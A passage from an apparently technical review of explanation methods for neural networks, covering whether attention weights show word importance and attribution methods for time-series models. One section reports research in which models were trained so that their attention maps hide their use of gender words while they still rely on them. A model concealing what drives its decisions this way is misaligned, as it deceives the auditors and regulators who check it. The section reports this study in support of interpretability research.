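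In their most revealing comparison, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Agreement between attention weights and gradients then rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks, with comparable accuracy. Part of this rise is automatic, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which makes each word's gradient proportional to its weight in this simple model. But agreement with leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average. Attention seems to be a much better guide to word importance when hidden states do not mix information from different positions.

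Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights lead to a different output. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They constructed weights that favoured "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if two such different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can show which word was responsible.

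Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained text classifiers, but their conclusion was milder. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. A later review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), cites a study in which attention matched importance measures on tasks with two sequences, such as a question and a passage, but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's correlations do not follow this pattern, since attention's agreement with gradients was 0.20 for questions about news articles, which involve two sequences, and 0.37 for film reviews, which involve one.

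### Models trained to hide what they use

The constructed weights have an obvious weakness as evidence, because the model never produced them and nobody would have seen them as an explanation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, therefore trained models whose real weights were misleading. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to the training objective:

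*R* = −λ log(1 − *A*)

where *A* is the total attention on those words. With *A* = 0.5 the penalty is 0.69λ, and with *A* = 0.01 it is only 0.01λ, so training pushes attention away from the chosen words.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data they had skewed so that gender helped. Without the penalty for attending to gender words such as "Ms." and "she", an LSTM placed 50.3 per cent of its attention on them. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. Accuracy was 93.3 per cent when the researchers removed the gender information from the text, so the penalized model was presumably still using it. People who saw the manipulated attention believed that the model ignored gender. The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence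 added, penalizing attention to the review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent.

Two of the gaps in the argument from attention to importance let the models use the gender words while giving them little attention. Recurrent connections passed information from the gender words to neighbouring words, which then received the attention. When Pruthi and colleagues blocked that route, models tended to enlarge the hidden states of the gender words, so that a tiny weight multiplied a large vector. Ordinary training does not reward a model for hiding its use of gender, so these results do not establish that normal attention maps are wrong. But they do mean that a regulator cannot accept low attention as proof that a model does not use an input, at least without knowing how the developer trained it.

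### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Training shapes the attention layer together with the rest of the network, so replacing its weights by hand breaks the model under study. A long review also has so many weights (179 on average) for one output that an alternative set is bound to exist. They also regard attention as one explanation among several possible ones, so a second set of weights does not make the first false.

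They then proposed their own tests, mostly on the same data. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect. The lower four rows come from a simple model that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights from the source named in each row.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Long film reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
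| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The top two rows show whether the model needs attention at all. On two news datasets that are not in the table, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of them, posts about hockey and baseball, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations of attention weights with both gradients and leave-one-out scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the LSTM from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone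 changed the attention considerably, so large differences between heat maps for these patients are less surprising than they seem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer version of the alternative-weights test by training an entire adversarial model to match the original outputs while making its attention as different as possible. On all four datasets, some adversary was as accurate as the original even though its attention differed by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. This confirms part of Jain and Wallace's claim with weights that a model really produces. Wiegreffe and Pinter say it should make anyone looking for one true explanation in attention more cautious.

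They emphasise the lower half of the table more. The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and usually did poorly with adversarial weights. Anaemia was the exception, which they attribute partly to the few telling words in those records. The diabetes result also needs some caution, because the adversary was less accurate than the original model (0.690 against 0.775).

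The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. They don't necessarily show which words this LSTM used for this patient, because a word can be informative in general and still have little effect on one prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

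### Weighting by norms and attention rollout

One repair deals with the size of what each weight multiplies. In a transformer, each position's content passes through a learned transformation *f* before the weighted sum. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), whose work *Order in the Court* (2021) lists among the responses to Jain and Wallace, take the size of the transformed vector into account. The score is its norm (its length) after weighting:

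score<sub>t</sub> = ‖α<sub>t</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)‖

If the transformed vectors for hours 4 to 6 have lengths of 1, 2 and 0.5, the scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and hour 5 correctly ranks first. This would also expose a model whose reliance on a word is hidden by a tiny weight and a large vector. But length doesn't capture direction, so hour 5 would still score 0.6 if its vector pointed towards survival instead of death. RETAIN's formula also multiplies by the output weights, so it shows whether a code raised or lowered the risk.

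Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with mixing across the layers of a transformer. It first averages each layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, to represent the connection that carries each position's content past the attention layer unchanged. It then multiplies the layers together:

rollout = (½*A*<sub>L</sub> + ½*I*) × … × (½*A*<sub>1</sub> + ½*I*)

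Suppose that in layer 1 "bad" gives "not" a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while "not" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "bad" gives "not" a weight of 0.2 and itself 0.8. After averaging with the identity matrix, "bad" gives "not" 0.3 and itself 0.7 in layer 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. The rollout score of "not" for "bad" is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. This is almost twice its raw weight in layer 2, because the representation of "bad" already contained information from "not" after layer 1.

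Rollout tracks where information could have travelled but not what it contained. It uses neither the size nor the direction of the vectors, skips the layers between the attention layers, and assumes that half of the information bypasses attention. It also gives the same scores whichever output is being explained. Norms in one layer, by contrast, measure what moved in that layer but not which words had mixed in earlier.

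Combining attention with its gradient takes the model's output into account directly. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that this combination was better than attention alone at predicting which words would change a decision. But gradients also work without attention, and Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency measures already exist. One answer is that attention weights require no computation beyond the prediction itself, though combining them with gradients removes this advantage.

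### Time series, speech and legal text since 2025

With measurements, researchers can build artificial data in which they know the important time steps. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) did this in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, using eight datasets that depended on chosen past hours. They compared the attention maps of three existing forecasting transformers with those of their own model, CrossScaleNet. PatchTST's maps roughly matched the important hours. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's maps failed on two datasets in particular, and iTransformer's did not find the hours at all. iTransformer's failure may be weak evidence about attention over time, because the model treats each variable's whole history as one item and so compares variables rather than hours.

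Delibasoglu and Heintz judged the maps from their own model, CrossScaleNet, to be the best, mostly by eye, and admit that even these did not always find the exact time steps. On real data, they used deletion tests, keeping or removing the top-ranked time steps. With the top tenth of time steps in an air-pollution dataset, CrossScaleNet had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.373 against 0.139 for PatchTST and 0.076 for iTransformer. With half of the time steps, PatchTST did better than CrossScaleNet, at 0.519 against 0.432. Each map was tested on its own model, so the scores also reflect how each model handles missing data. The comparison includes no random maps.

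Delibasoglu and Heintz also mention a classifier that uses attention to identify important segments of electrocardiograms. If a cardiologist agreed that those segments were important, that would be evidence only that they are plausible, because the network could attend to the right heartbeat and still base its prediction on information its hidden state had stored earlier.

Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence, and the results can differ even for the same attention mechanism. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the measured effect of interventions in a system that detects fake speech. The correlation was 0.62 (*p* = 0.03) for replayed recordings, but −0.28 (*p* = 0.35) for computer-generated speech, which is no evidence of a relationship. On computer-generated speech, the model consistently attended to a branch with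 handcrafted voice cues, yet removing the branch reduced its errors. The attention maps were numerically stable in both settings, so checking their stability would not have revealed the difference.

Some researchers still defend attention as an explanation, but they also test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention is one possible explanation, not the only one. It then removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks how the predictions change.

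The long disagreement is partly due to different meanings of "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that every measure of faithfulness assumes a particular reading of what an explanation claims. An attention map could mean only that the model combined its hidden states in these proportions, which is true by construction. It could mean that no other weights would have given the same output, which Jain and Wallace's alternative weights disprove for many texts. Or it could mean that the prediction would change if the highlighted hours were different. A doctor who sees hour 6 highlighted will probably read it the third way, and only an intervention on that particular model can check that reading.

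## Multivariate attribution: which variable mattered, and when

A multivariate attribution method gives each variable *i* at each time step *t* its own score, *R*<sub>i,t</sub>. For the intensive-care record this means eighteen scores. A doctor might hope to manage with a score for each hour and another for each vital sign, but those totals do not determine the scores behind them. Suppose two methods score two vital signs over two hours:

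| | Method A, hour 5 | Method A, hour 6 | Method B, hour 5 | Method B, hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods give totals of 4 for heart rate, 2 for blood pressure, 4 for hour 5 and 2 for hour 6. But according to method A, the network used only the heart rate at hour 5 and the blood pressure at hour 6. Scores that cancel out, such as +3 and −3 at the same hour, also don't show up in the totals.

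### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for images, starts from the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. The amounts at every layer must add up to the output, a requirement called conservation:

*f*(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub> (last layer) = … = Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub> (inputs)

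Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it. Under the sharing rule that Shickel and Rashidi give, unit *i* receives from unit *j* in the layer above

*R*<sub>i←j</sub> = *R*<sub>j</sub> × *a*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>h</sub> *a*<sub>h</sub>*w*<sub>hj</sub>

where *a* is an activation and *w* a weight. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs. The first has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1, and the second has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 1 and 2 to the unit's sum, so the first receives a third of the relevance and the second two-thirds, which is 2 and 4.

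The rule works badly when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.9, the relevance of 6 would split into 180 and −174. These still add up to 6, so conservation holds, but the scores are unusable. Shickel and Rashidi present this as one possible rule, and a different rule can give different scores for the same network and patient.

Shickel and Rashidi report that Sturm and colleagues applied LRP to brain recordings and found patterns that made neurophysiological sense, which is evidence of plausibility. Arras and colleagues deleted the words that LRP ranked highest, and performance fell significantly. This is better evidence of faithfulness, but it comes from text. Shickel and Rashidi concede that researchers do not mainly use these techniques for multivariate attribution, but include them in the group because they can be used that way.

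DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences instead of gradients. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a record with normal vital signs. In the earlier example, where the risk score stops rising once the heart rate is 20 beats above normal, the gradient at 30 beats is zero, but DeepLIFT passes back the whole difference of 0.6. It needs only one forward and backward pass, while integrated gradients need many. However, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores, because the scores depend on how each network arranges its layers.

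### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are readings and the payout is the prediction. Suppose a model sees some or all of the readings from hour 6:

| Readings the model sees | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Heart rate | 0.20 |
| Blood pressure | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

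Adding the heart rate first raises the risk by 0.10, and adding it after the blood pressure raises it by 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The blood pressure adds 0.20 or 0.50, so its value is 0.35. Together they account for the full rise of 0.60, whereas erasing each reading separately would give 0.40 and 0.50, which is too much. With more readings, the average runs over every order in which they could arrive:

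φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all readings and *S* runs over the subsets without reading *i*. The two values in the example do not show that half of the rise, 0.30, appears only when the model sees both readings. The formula divides that joint effect equally between them.

Calculating exact Shapley values for the intensive-care record requires the model's output for 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, subsets of readings. KernelSHAP therefore samples only some of the subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the sum's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The user must also choose what replaces the readings left out of each subset.

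*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks by treating groups of readings as single players. For event scores, a player is all the readings at one time step, and for feature scores, it is one variable over the whole record. Cell scores concern one variable at one step. For the intensive-care record, event scores need at most 64 subsets and feature scores only eight. The event and feature scores are calculated separately, so they do not necessarily equal the totals of the cell scores.

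Bento and colleagues explained a bank's model for detecting account takeovers. When the model flagged a sequence, the latest event contributed on average only 41 per cent of the score, but the oldest events mattered so little that the researchers could cut flagged sequences to a tenth of their length. The client's age also received a notably high attribution. This led the researchers to check the model's errors, where they found more false alarms for older clients, a real fault that they could confirm without the explanation.

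TimeSHAP explains one prediction, but a bedside model may make a new prediction every hour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to explain each intermediate prediction using the time steps up to that point.

### Right time steps, wrong variables

By 2020, many methods could score every reading, but there was little evidence that the high scores were on the right readings. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested this on 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They generated background values with seven random processes, including plain noise, noisy waves and series in which each value depends on earlier ones. They planted a signal in chosen readings, usually by adding 1 for one class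 and subtracting 1 for the other.

The signal had ten layouts. In some, the signal block covered more than 35 per cent of the cells, and in others less than 10 per cent. "Rare time" datasets had the signal in most variables for a short period, and "rare feature" datasets had it in a few variables for most of the record. The block could stay in place or move between samples, and in two layouts its position determined the class.

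The researchers trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They reported results only for models with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They scored the inputs with ten methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, three methods that remove or shuffle readings, and several approximations of Shapley values. Random scores served as a control.

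To test a set of scores, the researchers masked the highest-scoring cells until they had removed a given share of the total saliency. They filled the gaps with new draws from the original random process, so the network never received an unnatural input. This is possible only with synthetic data. They then measured precision, the share of the high scores that lay on planted cells, and recall, the extent to which planted cells received high scores. Both measures weight cells by their scores, and the researchers also calculated them separately for time steps and for variables.

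Suppose only the blood pressure at hour 6 carries a signal. A method gives blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen at that hour scores of 5, 4 and 3, and gives every other reading zero. All of the saliency is at the right hour, so precision over time is 1. Precision over individual readings is only 0.42, because blood pressure receives 5 of the total score of 12.

Most methods usually found the informative time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps, whether or not it carried a signal. Recall over variables was therefore very high and precision very low. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, masking the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as much as masking cells at random.

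The results are also evidence against ranking methods by ordinary deletion tests alone, because the methods whose top-ranked cells reduced accuracy fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall. However, a faithful method can also score low recall. If a network classifies a sample from one corner of a large informative block, a faithful method would leave the rest of the block unmarked. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative cells.

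Ismail and colleagues looked for the cause by rearranging images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, which they fed to a TCN as 28 variables over 28 steps, two variables over 392 steps, or one variable over 784 steps. The saliency maps were readable with one variable but harder to read with two or 28. Maps from a network that treated the digit as an ordinary image were also readable. They concluded that the methods confuse time with variables when an input has both. They judged the maps by eye from a few examples and described the mathematical reason as an open question. Part of the reason may be that the first layer of a TCN combines all the variables at a time step in the same filters, so the variables' gradients share most of the path back from the output.

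They warn against turning every time series into an image to get better maps, since the model's accuracy often falls.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, uses what the methods did well. It first finds the important time steps and only then compares the variables within them:

1. Compute an ordinary saliency map with any method.
2. Set every variable at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is that step's time relevance.
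3. For each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the variable's relevance.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score.

If masking hour 6 changes the attribution map by 10, and masking only heart rate or only blood pressure at that hour changes it by 2 or 7 respectively, multiplying the hour's change by each variable's change gives final scores of 20 for heart rate and 70 for blood pressure. The original map may have given the two readings nearly equal scores. Time steps whose change falls below the threshold score zero, so their variables don't need to be masked separately.

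The published algorithm is inconsistent about the third step. In the wording, a variable is masked at one time step, but in the formula it is set to zero over the whole record. The formula would therefore give each variable the same relevance at every hour. Multiplying hour scores by these variable scores can never produce method A's table from earlier, because a zero in one cell would require zeros along its entire row or column. The estimate of the computation required fits the wording better. A variant that needs less computation does mask each variable over the whole record, so it has this limit by design.

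With the plain gradient on a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The best of the three ordinary methods, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, reached 0.344 and 0.288 in the same two settings. Even with rescaling, average precision for the moving block was only 0.326, so about two-thirds of the high scores were still on noise. Rescaling did little for methods that add random noise to the input, such as SmoothGrad.

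If a record has 50 variables and 50 time steps, and a tenth of the steps are above the threshold, the method needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 saliency maps instead of one. The faster variant needs 100.

### Separate hidden states and learned decay

A model's designers can also keep the variables separate from the start. RETAIN does this for medical codes through its embeddings. IMV-LSTM, by Guo and colleagues, gives each variable its own hidden state and combines the states with attention. The heart-rate state at hour 6 summarizes all the heart rates up to that point, so the design separates variables better than it separates hours.

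GRU-D, by Che and colleagues, is a recurrent network for records with missing readings, and its explanation is a by-product of how it fills the gaps. When a variable is missing, the model moves its last reading *x*<sub>last</sub> towards the variable's average *x̄*:

*x̂* = γ *x*<sub>last</sub> + (1 − γ) *x̄*

The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the time since the last reading grows, at a rate the model learns for each variable. If the last blood pressure was 88 and the average is 120, a γ of 0.75 gives an estimate of 96 and a γ of 0.25 gives 112. A similar decay applies to the hidden state. According to Shickel and Rashidi, Che and colleagues used the learned rates to identify the variables whose current value mattered for predicting mortality and those for which the model relied more on past readings.

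These rates show how long the model keeps an old value, but they don't score each reading. A value kept for hours may have a tiny weight in the prediction. The rates are also the same for every patient, so they poorly explain why one patient received a high risk.

### FIT and WinIT: changes in the prediction

The methods that followed the 2020 review mostly work on finished models. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT, which asks how much of the change in a prediction one new reading explains. It measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a set of readings *S* at time *t*,

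FIT = KL(now ‖ before) − KL(now ‖ before plus *S*)

"Now" is the prediction from everything up to time *t*, "before" is the prediction without any reading from time *t*, and "before plus *S*" adds only the chosen readings. Suppose the risk was 0.30 before the hour 6 readings and 0.70 after them. The first divergence is 0.339. If the model would give 0.65 after seeing only the new blood pressure, the second divergence is 0.006, and the blood pressure scores 0.339 − 0.006 = 0.333. If it would give 0.40 after seeing only the new heart rate, the heart rate scores 0.155. A reading that moves the prediction away from its current value gets a negative score.

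To find out what the model would predict from the blood pressure alone, FIT has to fill in the other readings. It trains a second network to generate plausible values given the patient's past and the known reading, then averages the model's predictions over many draws. The inputs stay realistic if the second network is good. The same calculation can score several vital signs as a set, which suits cases where a doctor worries only when heart rate and blood pressure change together.

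The results depended on the task. In a simple dataset where a spike in one variable changed the label, FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.866, below the 0.932 of a method that just replaced readings with random ones from the data. RETAIN's scores were close to zero on the spikes. In a harder dataset that switched between two hidden states, FIT reached 0.171 and the next best method 0.041. The correct answer in that dataset was the moment the state changed, which is what FIT is designed to detect.

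A reading can also affect later predictions. A drug given at hour 2 might affect the risk only at hour 5, but FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the current prediction. WinIT, by Leung and colleagues, adds up a reading's effects over a window of later predictions. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) says that WinIT also accounts for dependencies between variables across time.

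### Dynamask and TimeX: learned masks

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) objected in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that methods such as SHAP treat readings as separate features and ignore their order. Their example is a simple model that recommends selling a share just after its price peaks. Recognizing a peak takes three consecutive prices, so the meaning of each price depends on its neighbours.

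Their method, Dynamask, learns a number *m* between 0 and 1 for every reading, and replaces the reading with a blend of itself and a local average:

*x*′ = *m x* + (1 − *m*) μ

For the heart rate at hour 5, the average μ over hours 4 to 6 is (97 + 112 + 118)/3 = 109. The model receives the real value of 112 when *m* = 1 and the average of 109 when *m* = 0. This avoids the absurd heart rate of zero, but on a steadily rising series the local average is so close to the real value that masking removes almost nothing. For forecasting, where later values are unknown, a version of the average uses only past readings.

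Training adjusts the mask to keep the model's prediction unchanged while preserving only a chosen fraction of the readings. If the user allows one-ninth of the eighteen readings, a penalty pushes the two largest mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. As the user raises the fraction, more readings appear, roughly in order of importance. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer this to a full map of scores because a method that marks 90 per cent of the inputs does not make the model easier to understand. Another penalty discourages abrupt changes in importance between neighbouring time steps. The mask does not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

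Dynamask fits a new mask for every patient. TimeX, by Queen and colleagues, trains a second network to produce masks for new inputs. It trains this network together with a surrogate model that must preserve the relations between inputs that the original model learned. TimeX++ selects readings with a rule from information theory that rewards keeping what is useful for the prediction and discarding the rest.

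### TIMING and the problem of cancelling effects

By 2025 most specialized methods gave only unsigned scores, and researchers tested them by removing all the top-ranked readings at once. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, showed that this test unfairly favours some methods. Suppose one method finds two decisive readings. Removing the first lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.40, and then removing the second as well raises it back to 0.70. A weaker method finds two readings that each add 0.10 to the risk. The test gives the better method a score of 0 and the weaker one 0.20, because the better method's two large effects cancel.

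Their measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes readings one at a time and adds up the size of each change:

CPD = Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖*F*(*x* without top *k*) − *F*(*x* without top *k* + 1)‖₁

If we count only the change in risk, the first method now scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and the second still scores 0.20. The published version adds the changes in all class probabilities, which doubles both scores when there are two classes. A companion measure removes the lowest-ranked readings first, and a smaller total is better on that measure.

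The table shows how much the choice of measure mattered for a model that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Extrmask and ContraLSP are later methods that learn masks. Higher values are better in both columns.

| | Comprehensiveness × 100 (a fifth of readings masked) | CPD (50 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Dynamask | 1.63 | 0.052 |
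| WinIT | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| FIT | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| TimeX | −1.70 | 0.064 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.44 | 0.366 |

Jang and colleagues also showed that the older measures were easy to exploit. They ranked readings by their signed integrated gradients instead of the absolute values, so that masking removed mainly readings that supported the prediction. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a tenth of the readings were masked fell from 97.4 to 85.5 per cent. A lower share counts as better, so changing the ranking was enough to beat Extrmask's 93.0 per cent.

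TIMING modifies integrated gradients. The ordinary version scales all readings down to zero together, so a rising heart rate is still rising at every point on the path, and the model is never run on a record that breaks this pattern. TIMING scales down randomly chosen segments, leaves the others at their real values, and averages over many such choices. Unlike the ordinary version's scores, TIMING's do not add up to the change in the output.

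In the table, TIMING scored 0.366 and integrated gradients 0.342, a difference of about one standard error. On data from an industrial boiler, however, TIMING scored about twice as high (1.578 against 0.752). The scores also depend on which values replace the readings. In a second MIMIC-III test that replaced readings with zeros, the baseline that both methods use, TIMING scored 0.597 and integrated gradients 0.549. With average values, they scored 0.250 and 0.243, and an older gradient method based on Shapley values tied with TIMING.

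A method could also exploit CPD by alternating readings that raise the risk with readings that lower it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers not to use the signs in this way. CPD can rank methods differently from tests against planted signals. In the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, ContraLSP found far more of the planted readings than TIMING (an area under the recall curve of 0.851 against 0.434) at slightly higher precision, but had a lower CPD. Jang and colleagues reply that a model may not use the planted readings.

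Rankings of explanation methods vary between studies even on data with planted signals. On the dataset with two hidden states, Tonekaboni and colleagues found FIT far ahead, but Jang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.483 for FIT and 0.944 for LIME. The two studies use different measures and may count different cells as correct, but their results would still lead readers to choose different methods.

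### Comparisons from 2026

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach to explaining time series, and learned masks as more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP. Several comparisons from the same year favour the older gradient methods. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), integrated gradients had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than Dynamask and WinIT on two synthetic datasets and on electrocardiograms, where integrated gradients scored 0.418, Dynamask 0.328 and WinIT 0.305. Both synthetic datasets have a single variable, so they test only whether a method finds the right time steps.

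Fan and colleagues compared methods on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, using three models to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Integrated gradients and SHAP did better than random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, while LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random scores in three. The strongest method was a form of attention weighted by its gradients. It did better than integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the model had attention, and ran about 15 times faster. This supports the earlier evidence that attention is a useful guide to importance only when combined with gradients.

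Their ranking counts how often a method wins but ignores the margin. It also relies on removing readings together, so the readings' effects can cancel out, as Jang and colleagues described. The results on computing time are clearer. Explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, and Fan and colleagues advise hospitals against using either for such models.

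For forecasting, *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the past time steps that each method ranked highest with average values and checked the effect on the forecast. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps for which the explanation passed.

| | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers (ETTh1) | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
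| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

Of these four methods, TimeSHAP did best on two datasets and integrated gradients did best on the other two. Attention did worse than random scores on exchange rates and influenza. The test ranks past time steps, so a method could do well on it and still have the problem that Ismail and colleagues found within each step.

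*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) returned to planted signals, using four variables over 96 past steps. The data contain a clean signal that determines the future and an inferior copy that also helps predict it. Only the clean signal counts as correct, so if a model learned to rely partly on the copy, a faithful explanation would score lower for marking it.

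*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* raises a more basic objection, using models small enough to check by hand. Suppose that in all real data, the heart rate at hour 2 equals the heart rate at hour 1. One model forecasts hour 3 by copying hour 2. A second model takes hour 2 and adds half the difference between hours 1 and 2. That difference is always zero in real data, so both models make the same forecasts, and the paper argues that hour 1 should score zero for both. In its version of this test, KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods wrongly gave hour 1 some importance in the second model. ShapTime and TS-MULE had already failed an easier test, though TS-MULE missed the correct score of zero by only 0.01.

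According to the paper, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closer to meeting its conditions because they replace readings with more realistic values. But its standard is open to dispute, since the second model's formula contains the reading from hour 1. If a faulty sensor recorded the wrong heart rate at that hour, only the second model's forecast would change. A hospital engineer checking the possible effects of a sensor failure would want the score that is an error under the paper's standard.

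## Dividing by what is shown: time points, subsequences and whole sequences

Two doctors reviewed the sections of electrocardiograms that a classifier had highlighted and found no medical significance in them, because none covered a complete interval. On a second dataset, they judged about half of the explanations correct. Theissler and colleagues, who report this study, conclude that the highlighted points did not match the units doctors usually consider. A cardiologist looks at a whole wave or heartbeat, while most of the scores discussed so far apply to single time steps or readings.

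In 2022, Theissler and colleagues proposed grouping explanation methods for time series classifiers by whether their explanations consist of time points, subsequences or whole sequences.

| Family | What the user sees | Kinds of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time points | A score for each reading | Attributions, attention |
| Subsequences | A run of consecutive values | Pieces of the series, shapelets, short prototypes, frequency features |
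| Whole series | A complete series, or a summary of one | Prototypes, counterfactuals, overall statistics |
| Other | Something not made of series data | Decision rules, temporal logic, causal graphs |

For a series with *m* time steps and *d* variables, a time-point explanation is a set of scores *r*<sub>i,j</sub>, one for every reading. This family therefore includes most sequential saliency and multivariate attribution methods. Strictly, the definition excludes maps that give each time step a single score across several variables, but Theissler and colleagues include attention methods that weight whole time steps.

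A subsequence is an ordered run of values shorter than the series. It is "proper" if the values come directly from the series without gaps, and "improper" if the series need not contain them exactly. The last three blood pressure readings of the intensive-care patient, 110, 96 and 88, form a proper subsequence. A typical fall of 112, 98 and 86, calculated from many patients' readings, is improper.

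Methods that look for proper subsequences often simplify the series first, most commonly with SAX, an algorithm that cuts the series into equal pieces, averages each piece and replaces each average with a letter. The patient's six heart rates, cut into pairs, average 83, 90 and 115. With two letters, SAX would write *a* for values below the overall average of 96 and *b* for values above it, so the series becomes *aab*. A classifier can then describe each class by its typical letter patterns. A badly chosen piece length can split a pattern or average it away.

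### What changes when the unit is the basis

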